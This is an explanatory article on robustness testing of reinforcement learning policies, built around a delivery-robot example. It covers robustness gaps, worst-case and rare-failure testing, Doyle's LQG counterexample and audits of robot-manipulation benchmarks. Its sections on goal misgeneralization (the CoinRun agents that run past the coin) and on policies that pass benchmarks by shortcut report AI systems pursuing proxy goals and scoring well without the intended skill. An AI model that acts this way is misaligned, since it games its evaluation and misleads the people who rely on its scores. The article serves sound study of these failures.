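# Detecting reinforcement learning policies that succeed at their task but fail robustness tests

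## What it means to pass a task and fail a robustness probe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train walking robots, vehicle controllers and game-playing programs. Training produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the system observes to what it does next.

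Developers mostly judge a policy by how often it completes its task in conditions close to those it was trained in. A policy can score near 100% on that measure and still fail when a small thing changes, such as the angle of a camera or the time a command takes to reach a motor. Robustness testing makes such changes on purpose and measures their effect on performance. It matters most where failures do serious harm. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) name autonomous driving, clinical trials and robotics among the fields that need such testing.

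### A delivery robot as a decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model for a task such as carrying parcels by wheeled robot from a mail room to the offices on one floor of a building. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes such a process as having a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. For the robot, a state records its position and speed and the locations of people and doors. An action is a pair of wheel speeds, which the policy sends ten times a second. The transition rule, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than the current state affects those probabilities. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state.

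Suppose that the robot earns 100 points for a delivery, loses one point for every second on the way, and loses 50 for a collision, which ends the run. One complete run, from a starting state to success, failure or time-out, is a rollout. The return is the total reward over a rollout: 30 points for a clean delivery in 70 seconds, minus 90 for a collision after 40. Chance enters every rollout, because people step out of offices and wheels slip, so training aims at the expected return,

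$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

A policy's return can rise without the policy succeeding more often. The building's managers want the parcel at the right door within three minutes and without a collision, and each rollout either meets that criterion or does not. Further training could raise the return only by speeding up deliveries that already succeed.

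### Nominal success

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, expresses the success criterion as a function $G$ that equals 1 if a rollout meets the criterion. Nominal success is then the expected value of $G$ under the standard test conditions:

$$S_0(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, D_0)}\left[G(\tau)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout and $D_0$ is the distribution from which the tester draws starting states and conditions. For the delivery robot, $D_0$ might cover every office on the floor, a dry carpet, daytime lighting, and commands that reach the wheels within 20 milliseconds. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the tester estimates it from the share of rollouts that succeed. The robot succeeds in 98 of 100, which gives an estimate of 0.98 with a margin of error.

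The tester chooses the nominal conditions $D_0$, and the choice can be surprising. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports tests of reinforcement learning policies that control a simulated pendulum whose motor sometimes pushes the wrong way. The nominal probability of a reversal is 0.10, so a perfectly reliable motor, which most people would consider normal, is a departure from the nominal conditions. A nominal success rate therefore means little unless the tester states what the nominal conditions are.

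### What a probe changes

A probe changes the standard conditions but keeps the goal and the success criterion the same. The simplest change is to start the robot in a different state, such as facing a wall or in a corridor that rarely came up in training. Gu and colleagues describe modules, which they call disruptors, that alter other parts of the loop between policy and world. An observation-disruptor takes the true state $s_t$ and passes an altered one, $\tilde{s}_t$, to the policy, as a tilted camera would. An action-disruptor takes the chosen action $a_t$ and sends a different one, $\tilde{a}_t$, to the wheels. An environment-disruptor changes the dynamics, as a heavy parcel or a wet floor would.

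How to interpret a failure depends on whether the probe changed the policy's observations or the environment's dynamics. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that changing observations leaves the true state of the world unchanged, while changing dynamics gives the same action a slightly different effect. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses simple probes of actions and dynamics. It trains policies only in the nominal environment, then tests them with altered actions, weaker control forces, and poles longer or shorter than the one in training.

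*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also distinguishes changes by when they occur. The tester sets a static shift, such as a crookedly mounted camera, before the rollout and holds it fixed. A runtime intervention, such as someone knocking the camera, happens during the rollout.

Whether a changed test still counts as the same task depends on what must stay fixed. For visual changes, *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule that the correct action must be the same before and after. New lighting in the corridor passes that rule. A delayed command does not, because a robot whose brakes respond late should brake earlier. A delay is still a legitimate probe under a looser rule that only the goal must stay fixed, since the robot has the same delivery to make. Under that rule, the tester must show that a competent policy could still reach the goal.

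### The gap, the ratio and the missing information

Now let the testers hold back every command by 300 milliseconds, in every rollout, and change nothing else. The robot succeeds in 41 of 100. Writing $S_\phi$ for success under probe $\phi$, two summaries are in common use:

$$\text{robustness gap} = S_0(\pi) - S_\phi(\pi), \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{S_\phi(\pi)}{S_0(\pi)}.$$

For the robot, the gap is 57 percentage points and the ratio is 0.42. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both quantities but subtracts the other way round, so a loss appears as a negative number. The ratio helps in comparing policies that start from different success rates. It can also make a poor policy look good, since one that falls from 50% to 45% has a ratio of 0.90. This is a reason to print both success rates beside the ratio. The gap works the same way for returns, but the ratio can be undefined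 or misleading because a return can be zero or negative.

The policy's score of 98 on nominal rollouts does not predict its score of 41 under delay, because none of the nominal rollouts included a long delay. They therefore don't show what the robot does after it overshoots a turn and ends up at an angle to the doorway. Two policies could behave identically in every state that nominal rollouts reach and completely differently in the states that a delay causes. Both would score 98 on nominal rollouts, but under delay one might score 41 and the other 95.

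Adding a few delayed runs to the nominal test helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a fraction $w$ of the nominal rollouts have the delay. Even if every other rollout succeeds, success in the delayed ones need only be at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - S_0}{w}.$$

With $S_0 = 0.98$ and delays in 2% of rollouts, the lower bound on success in delayed rollouts is zero, because the policy could fail all of them and still succeed in 98% of rollouts overall. With delays in 10% of rollouts, the bound rises to 80%. A high average success rate therefore limits how badly a policy can do in a hard condition only if that condition is common in the rollouts.

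Real policies show the same pattern. One static shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* applies a fixed delay or changes how often the policy issues or revises its actions. Under this shift, the robot policy FastWAM's success rate falls from a nominal 97.8% to 2.8%, while LingBot-VA's falls only from 98.5% to 86.7%. The benchmark does not describe either policy as trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about that training method.

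*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tests reinforcement learning policies that manage the treatment of simulated cancer patients using PSA, a blood marker. One policy keeps the disease from progressing for an average of 50.35 months under nominal conditions, but only 32.96 months when random errors disturb the PSA readings. A second policy, trained with such errors, averages 45.94 months under nominal conditions and 44.49 months with the errors. A developer who saw only the nominal results would choose the first policy, which does far worse when measurements are imperfect.

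Nominal success still gives some information about robustness. Among the seven robot policies that Chen and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest nominal success (79.00%) also has the lowest success under perturbation (39.68%). Nominal success is much less useful for telling good policies apart. Two of the seven have the same nominal score, 95.00%, but score 57.38% and 49.67% when perturbed.

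### Three questions that share the word "robust"

Researchers do not agree on what a robust policy is. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects several published definitions, some covering only uncertainty about the dynamics and others also covering disturbed inputs. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines a robust policy as one that maximises reward under a bad or even adversarial model of the world. Three questions underlie these definitions, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

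A manager who asks how the robot will cope with the usual wet floors, dim corridors and slow networks wants to know its expected success over a distribution of ordinary variations. A fixed suite of perturbations estimates this average, but the result depends on how the perturbations are weighted. Chen and colleagues weight their 22 types of perturbation equally, and ten types affect vision while only two affect the environment, so their overall average depends heavily on vision. It would match a robot's performance in a particular building only if problems occurred there in the same proportions. Averages also hide the bad cases. D'urso and colleagues report a simulated two-armed robot, trained by imitating demonstrations and not by reinforcement learning, that succeeds in 96% of clean runs. Its mean success over 22 visual changes is 30%, and its success under the worst of them is 4%.

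That 4% is the worst result on a list that the testers wrote in advance. To ask about the worst case proper is to ask what the most damaging disturbance could do, given a limit on its size. The limit is the perturbation budget, for example "any delay up to 300 milliseconds on each command". With $\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ for the set of adversaries that stay within a budget $\varepsilon$, the worst-case return is

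$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi;\varepsilon) = \inf_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi, \nu\right].$$

Chi and colleagues give a version of the worst case in which an adversary picks the dynamics from all those within a set distance of the nominal ones. Methods for training robust policies search for the policy with the highest worst-case return. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes this search for the case where the adversary disturbs the policy's actions. A tester keeps the policy fixed and searches only for the worst case.

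A constant delay of 300 milliseconds is within the robot's budget, so its worst-case success rate can be no higher than its true success rate under that delay, estimated at about 41% in the test. The worst case may be much lower, since an adversary could leave the robot alone in open corridors and delay its commands only at doorways. The right way to test for this is to train an adversary to find such a strategy. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was weak.

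Neither of these answers tells the building's insurers how often the robot will injure someone. That is a question about the probability of a rare failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

where $x$ is a sequence of disturbances, $p$ is a model of how likely each sequence is, $f(x)$ is the course of events that follows, and $\psi$ is the safety requirement. They keep this task apart from falsification, which looks for any disturbance that causes a failure, and from the search for the most likely failure. A falsification method can stop after one hit. As *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes, such methods tend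 to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, so they cannot say how much probability the failures carry between them. A hundred ordinary rollouts say almost nothing about an event that happens once in 100,000.

| Question | What the tester measures | Test that answers it | What the tester must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the policy do under ordinary variation? | Average success over a set of probes | Fixed perturbation suite | The probes and their weights |
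| How badly can a disturbance of limited size hurt it? | Worst-case return within a budget | Adversary trained against the policy | The budget |
| How often will a serious failure occur? | Probability of failure | Sampling methods built for rare events | A model of how likely disturbances are |

Some standards fall between average and worst-case performance. Gu and colleagues mention conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst few per cent of outcomes. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) require a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, arguing that training against the worst case is often too conservative and reduces nominal performance. Their experiments use image classifiers. With a control policy, an early mistake changes every state that follows, so a small set of harmful perturbations could matter more for a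 robot than for a classifier.

### The order of work

The tester first chooses probes that a policy could pass, because failing an impossible probe reveals nothing about the policy. The tester then runs the fixed suite, which is easy to repeat and shows which part of the loop is weak. If delays hurt the robot's performance and dim lighting does not, the tester can attack the commands next, although a trained adversary may also find a weakness where the suite found none. Developers who then repair the policy need to train a new adversary against it, because the old one learned to exploit the old policy.

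Estimates of rare failures come later because they need the most preparation, including an exact definition of the failure, a believable model of the disturbances, and often a great many simulated rollouts. The report to the building's managers comes last and should give the conditions for each result: 98 successes in 100 runs under nominal conditions, and 41 in 100 with every command delayed by 300 milliseconds.

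## Why a policy can succeed at its task and still be fragile

A fragile policy has high nominal success but fails probes that a competent policy could pass. The delivery robot, which usually fails when its commands arrive late, is fragile if some other policy could cope with the same delay. Even careful training can produce a fragile policy, because the algorithm searches for a high return in the training conditions, and that return may not measure the weakness.

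### Policies that tie in training

Two policies that differ only in states that training never reaches earn the same return in training, so an algorithm that learns only from the return cannot tell which is better. Which one it produces depends on the network's design, its starting weights and chance. The same problem arises in self-play, in which a game-playing policy trains against copies of itself and so gets no feedback on positions that those copies never reach.

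Training can also favour the fragile policy. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With a limited set of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so map-reading earns more reward in training. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% correctly, looking through the windows would have been the better policy.

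Ghosh and colleagues also built a small task in which the loss is easy to calculate. The policy sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is. A correct guess ends the run, while a wrong guess loses one point and the policy guesses again. DQN, a standard algorithm, learned to give the same answer to the same picture every time. That is optimal for the training pictures, but if the policy guesses wrong on a new picture, it repeats the same wrong guess at every step.

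Two policies that lose no points on the training pictures can perform very differently on a new one. Suppose that, given the training data, the new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1, and that a run stops after 100 guesses. A policy that always answers "shirt" loses 100 points if the picture shows a coat, for an average loss of 10. A policy that tries "coat" after "shirt" has failed loses only one point in that case, for an average loss of 0.1.

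A policy with no memory cannot rule out its earlier guesses, but it can guess at random. If it guesses label $y$ with probability $q_y$, it makes $1/q_y - 1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct. Writing $p_y$ for the probability that $y$ is correct, and ignoring the limit of 100 guesses, the expected loss is

$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{q_y} - 1\right), \qquad \text{which is smallest when } q_y \propto \sqrt{p_y}.$$

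For the picture above, the policy should guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of the time. Its average loss is then 0.6, which is sixteen times better than always guessing "shirt", even though random guessing looks like a mistake whenever the label is known.

The general version of the argument uses a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the policy does not see the whole state. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the evidence from training and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability, given that evidence, that $\mathcal{M}$ is the true environment. In what Ghosh and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP, each run begins by drawing an environment $\mathcal{M}$ from this distribution, and the policy must act without seeing which one it got. They prove that return in this process equals expected return at test time:

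$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\right].$$

The policy that maximises this quantity generally needs memory, because early events in a run give information about which environment it is in. It may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. For example, looking through windows is suboptimal for a robot that knows how to read the map, but it may help a robot that is unsure how to read it. A policy that maximises return in any single environment can do arbitrarily worse than the policy that maximises this quantity. Adding random actions during training is a common remedy, but it can fail just as badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the policy should be in each situation.

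The equation holds only if the tester has the right prior $P(\mathcal{M})$, which nobody has for a real building. The argument also covers only new situations of the same kind as those in training, so it does not extend to a probe such as a long delay that never occurred in training.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a rough remedy, LEEP, on four procedurally generated video games. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with the combined policy. After training on 200 levels, it earned higher returns on new levels than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in three of the games and about the same in the fourth. When PPO was trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its return on new levels fell as training went on and ended below that of the untrained, random policy.

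Training a policy on some conditions can destroy its performance on others, as a constructed case with language models shows. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) put one of six labels, A to F, in front of each multiple-choice question. The questions themselves did not depend on the label. The researchers first trained a small language model, by imitation, to behave like a mixture of 20 policies, each of which answers questions under three of the labels and refuses under the other three. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A, D and F. Accuracy under those labels rose to about 60%, and accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero.

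Their mathematical model explains the result. Let $w_i$ be the weight of policy $i$ in the mixture and $r_i$ its expected reward on the training questions. If each weight is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$ and training adjusts only the numbers $\eta_i$, then following the gradient of the expected reward gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j.$$

Policies with above-average reward gain weight, and the rest lose it. Only one of the 20 policies answers under all of A, D and F, so it comes to dominate. It is also the only one that refuses under all of B, C and E. If two policies tie for the highest reward $r^*$, the difference between their values of $\eta$ changes at the rate $(w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r)$. The policy that starts with more weight therefore pulls further ahead, even though both receive the same reward.

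The design made the fall to zero likely, because no policy in the mixture answered under all six labels. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of failure, but not how often ordinary training does so. In a simpler version with two policies, accuracy on the untrained questions also fell to zero with three other language models, one with 27 billion parameters. It fell to zero again when two different question sets replaced the labels. In another version, where the labels were years, training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn but left it at zero for 2027. Developers who retrain a policy on each failure as they find it could run into the same problem.

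### The right skill and the wrong goal

A shortcut is a cue or habit that lets a learner succeed under nominal conditions without the skill the task was meant to test. In reinforcement learning, a policy that relies on a shortcut can in effect pursue a different goal, using all the skill it learned in training.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

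On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" earn identical rewards, so they tie in the sense described above. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, meaning that the policy still acts capably in the new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the policy gets stuck or acts at random. Both failures can produce the same success rate, but they need different repairs.

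To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the policy's path is under a model of an agent pursuing some goal and under a model of a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, they generated paths to the goal's former location. These paths had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model, so the agent model fits far better. For paths that imitated a policy stuck after a change of starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device model. The calculation is practical only in tiny worlds. The definition also requires reward to be "low", a term that, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, Langosco and colleagues never formally define.

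Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence of even partial robustness, because a baseline policy that chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, since it is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the 3.63-point difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. They also observed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

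Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's method, and they scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, whose comparison is slightly more favorable to the agents. Those agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. In both cases, the success rate is hard to interpret without the score of a policy that lacks the skill.

Engineers cannot easily tell from the training setup which goal a policy has learned. PPO trains a second network output, called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept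 moving right, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have misjudged what the policy had learned.

It is also hard to predict which visual cues an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that, in 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The reward did not require this consistency. Agents trained on two goals in turn were still attracted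 to features of the earlier goal, even when the later goal lacked those features. A policy's behaviour under a probe can therefore depend on its whole training history, not only its final task.

Training on many levels does not solve the problem if the misleading cue is the same in all of them, but small changes that break the link between the cue and the goal can help a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent could then handle coins anywhere in the level. In a maze, however, agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Shortcuts also occur in games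 that nobody modified to produce them, such as Pong, where a policy can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### Optimal control without a safety margin

More varied training would help with ties and shortcuts. A different problem, which control engineers have known about since the 1970s, is that a controller can be optimal for exactly known dynamics and still fail when those dynamics change by 1%.

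The standard example comes from linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic in the state and the control effort, and the noise is Gaussian. The controller receives only noisy measurements. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from these measurements, then multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers, called gains, to produce the command. If the reward is the negative of the cost, this controller is also the optimal policy for a reinforcement learning problem.

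Engineers already knew that when a controller sees the full state without noise, the optimal feedback rule has a guaranteed safety margin in continuous time. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what guarantees remain once the controller has to estimate the state. The paper's abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The proof is a single counterexample with two state variables:

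$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $u$ is the command, $y$ is the measurement, $w$ is random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost adds up $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$ over time. The optimal feedback rule multiplies both state estimates by $-f$, and the optimal filter multiplies the measurement error by $d$ to correct both estimates, where

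$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}.$$

Now suppose that the actuator, such as a motor, delivers $m$ times the commanded force. The filter assumes that $m = 1$. The system is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient of the polynomial to be positive. The last two coefficients, which are the only ones that depend on $m$, are

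$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + (1-m)df.$$

Take $d = f = 10$, which corresponds to $q = \sigma = 60$. The full polynomial is

$$s^4 + 16s^3 + 66s^2 + \left[16 + 200(m-1)\right]s + \left[1 - 100(m-1)\right].$$

With a perfect actuator ($m = 1$), the closed-loop characteristic polynomial equals $(s^2 + 8s + 1)^2$, and the system is stable. The constant term reaches zero at $m = 1.01$, so an actuator more than 1% too strong makes the system unstable. An actuator about 7% too weak also makes it unstable.

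An unstable system does not always fail immediately. At $m = 1.02$ the polynomial has a root at about $+0.044$, so errors eventually double every 16 units of time. The system might still pass a test that lasts 10 units.

The upper limit on $m$ is $1 + 1/(df)$, so larger gains leave a smaller margin. The gains grow when the designer penalises errors more heavily relative to effort, or assumes stronger disturbances. Doyle wrote that engineers had often treated such adjustments as ways to make a controller less sensitive.

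Other controllers for the same system tolerate far more variation in actuator gain. The note *doyle counterexample* lists computed margins for $q = \sigma = 1$. The LQG controller keeps the system stable only while the gain is between 0.92 and 1.06 times its nominal value. A controller with access to the full state tolerates any gain above 0.471 times nominal, and a conventional industrial controller that uses only the measurement tolerates any gain above 0.333 times nominal. The LQG controller's narrow margin therefore comes from optimising this particular cost function, not from a limit of the system itself.

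In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) reproduced the problem with a learned policy. They used a version of Doyle's system with a time step of 0.1 seconds and searched for good policy parameters by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy came within 8.3% of the optimal cost but stayed stable only for actuator gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109. The exact optimum had an even narrower range, from 0.9802 to 1.0007, so further training towards it would have made the policy more fragile. They calculated the gradients exactly instead of estimating them from rollouts, which separates the effect of the objective from the errors of ordinary training.

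They suggest applying random disturbances to the commands during training. Larger disturbances widen the margin but cost some nominal performance.

Letting the policy observe the full state does not always restore the guarantee. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) shows that the margin can still be arbitrarily small in discrete time, where the controller acts at fixed intervals, as the delivery robot does. The problem also occurs in practice. According to *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), pure LQG controllers for the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors had unacceptable stability margins, while the existing hand-tuned controller met the requirements. Many optimal controllers do have comfortable margins, but Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee, so engineers have to measure the margin of each design.

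### Tests that a policy can pass without the skill

Sometimes the nominal test is weak, and a policy can pass it without the ability that people think the score measures. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) audited five popular simulated benchmarks for robot arms. The most widely used is LIBERO, on which the variants described earlier are based. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it.

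A policy can score highly on most of LIBERO without processing the written instructions the benchmark gives the robot, although a high score is supposed to require understanding them. Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately simple policy with 0.09 billion parameters and no language encoder, the component that processes text. Their policy needs only the task number because the benchmark takes its instructions from a fixed list. They trained it by imitation, without the large-scale robot data that leading models use. On three of LIBERO's four suites, it came within one percentage point of the best published result.

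| Benchmark | 0.09B policy | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN (new scene) | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (clean) | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small policy for each LIBERO suite and reported the saved version that scored best on the test itself. The benchmark's rules allow this. Without that selection, the policy's average over the four suites falls from 97.6% to 95.1%, which is still high for a policy that cannot read its instructions. The shortcut works less well on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, which vary objects and scenes more, and the small policy trails far behind there. On SimplerEnv, where instructions do not come from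 a small fixed list, it failed every time even with a text encoder.

Many reported improvements on these benchmarks may also be noise. Whether a gain is statistically significant depends on which individual trials each policy passed, but papers usually publish only an average success rate. Jiang and colleagues worked out when the averages are enough to determine significance. If an older policy succeeds in 490 of 500 trials (ten tasks with 50 trials each, the size of a LIBERO suite), a new policy's gain is never significant at the 5% level under their test with 492 successes, and always significant with 497. Between those scores, significance depends on the individual results.

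By this standard, only 19.8% of the record claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv were provably significant. The shares were higher on RoboCasa (53.3%) and RoboTwin 2.0 (73.7%), partly because fewer papers report results there and the gaps between scores are wider. For many of the remaining claims, the published averages are not enough to tell whether the improvement is significant. Record scores are therefore weak evidence of progress, even in nominal performance.

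The audit's most direct evidence of fragility comes from CALVIN, where a robot arm must complete chains of five tasks on a table with coloured blocks. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range of poses (positions and orientations), but the official test always uses the same ones. Jiang and colleagues drew new poses from the training range and changed nothing else. The average number of tasks that a policy called X-VLA completed per chain fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and the number of chains it finished fell from 709 to 459 out of 1,000. Two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, completed 0.75 and 0.50 fewer tasks on average. A difference between the test and the training data does not explain these failures.

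The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested had adapted to the narrow range of conditions that the official tests cover, rather than to the individual test cases. To check whether developers had fitted the policies to those cases, the researchers redrew LIBERO's fixed start states using the program that generated the originals. Over 10,000 rollouts for each of three policies, success changed by −0.62, +0.30 and −0.14 percentage points, no more than measurement noise. New task sequences on CALVIN also had little effect, changing the average by at most 0.11 tasks. Thousands more rollouts from the same generator would only have confirmed the high scores.

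A change to SimplerEnv's block-stacking task had a similar effect on the stronger policies. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's single camera makes height hard to judge, so policies may behave as if every block sits on the table. Stacked blocks appear in the training data, so the starting position was not new. The success rates of two weaker policies, 20.8% and 25.3% on the original task, hardly changed.

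Training data can also inflate a score. SimplerEnv is meant to test whether a policy trained on real robots transfers to a simulator, but its rules do not restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained four small policies, one per task, on simulated demonstrations recorded close to the official test positions. Together, the policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for the much larger X-VLA.

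The small policies in the audit learned by imitation, and the table leaves out published policies fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The audit therefore provides evidence about the tests but does not measure how fragile reinforcement learning makes a policy. A policy trained with reinforcement learning could also learn the LIBERO shortcut, since the reward for completing the task is the same whether the policy reads the instruction or looks up its number.

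Jiang and colleagues compare the benchmark to a written driving test that someone could pass by memorising the answers. Passing is not evidence of driving ability, though many who pass may still be good drivers. Similarly, they do not claim that high-scoring policies lack the skill.

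## Choosing probes that a competent policy could pass

A failed probe counts against a policy only if the task was still possible. If a pallet blocks the only corridor to an office, no delivery robot can get there. Before the first run, the tester therefore needs to state exactly what the policy should withstand and have some evidence that a competent policy could withstand it.

### Turning a vague claim into a test

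Nobody can test the claim that the delivery robot is "robust to sensor noise", because no particular result would contradict it. The claim becomes testable once the tester specifies five things.

| What the tester fixes | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Operating range | Every office on the floor, dry carpet, daytime lighting |
| What changes | Distance readings from the robot's laser scanner |
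| By how much | Up to 5 cm either way, with every value equally likely |
| When | A fresh error in every reading, from start to finish |
| Pass mark | Delivery within three minutes and without a collision in at least 90 of 100 rollouts |

How often the error is redrawn matters as much as its size, because two probes with the same perturbation budget can test different abilities. An error drawn uniformly from −5 to +5 cm has a standard deviation of 2.9 cm. If the scanner takes ten readings a second and each gets a fresh error, a policy with memory can average over a second and cut the standard deviation of its estimate to 0.9 cm. If the tester draws one error at the start and keeps it for the whole rollout, averaging does not help.

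The tester should write down all five items before any run, because someone who first sees the robot fail at 5 cm may decide that 3 cm was the realistic limit all along. Taking the limits from outside the test is safer. They could come from the scanner's data sheet, network logs or, for a legged robot, the forces and commands it could meet in practice.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) builds this step into a testing tool called AIProbe. The tester lists the environment's properties in a file, marks which may vary, and gives the allowed range for each. For example, gravity might stay fixed while friction varies. AIProbe then chooses test cases by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal intervals and draws a value from every interval. A hundred cases chosen this way cover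 the full range of each property, but not every combination of values.

### What a reference can prove

Let $c$ be the pass mark, written as a success rate. A probe $\phi$ is solvable if

$$\max_{\pi'} S_\phi(\pi') \ge c,$$

where the maximum runs over all policies that receive the same observations as the policy under test. Nobody can search all of those policies, but one that reaches the pass mark is enough to prove the probe solvable. Failures prove much less. If ten reference policies fail, an eleventh might still succeed.

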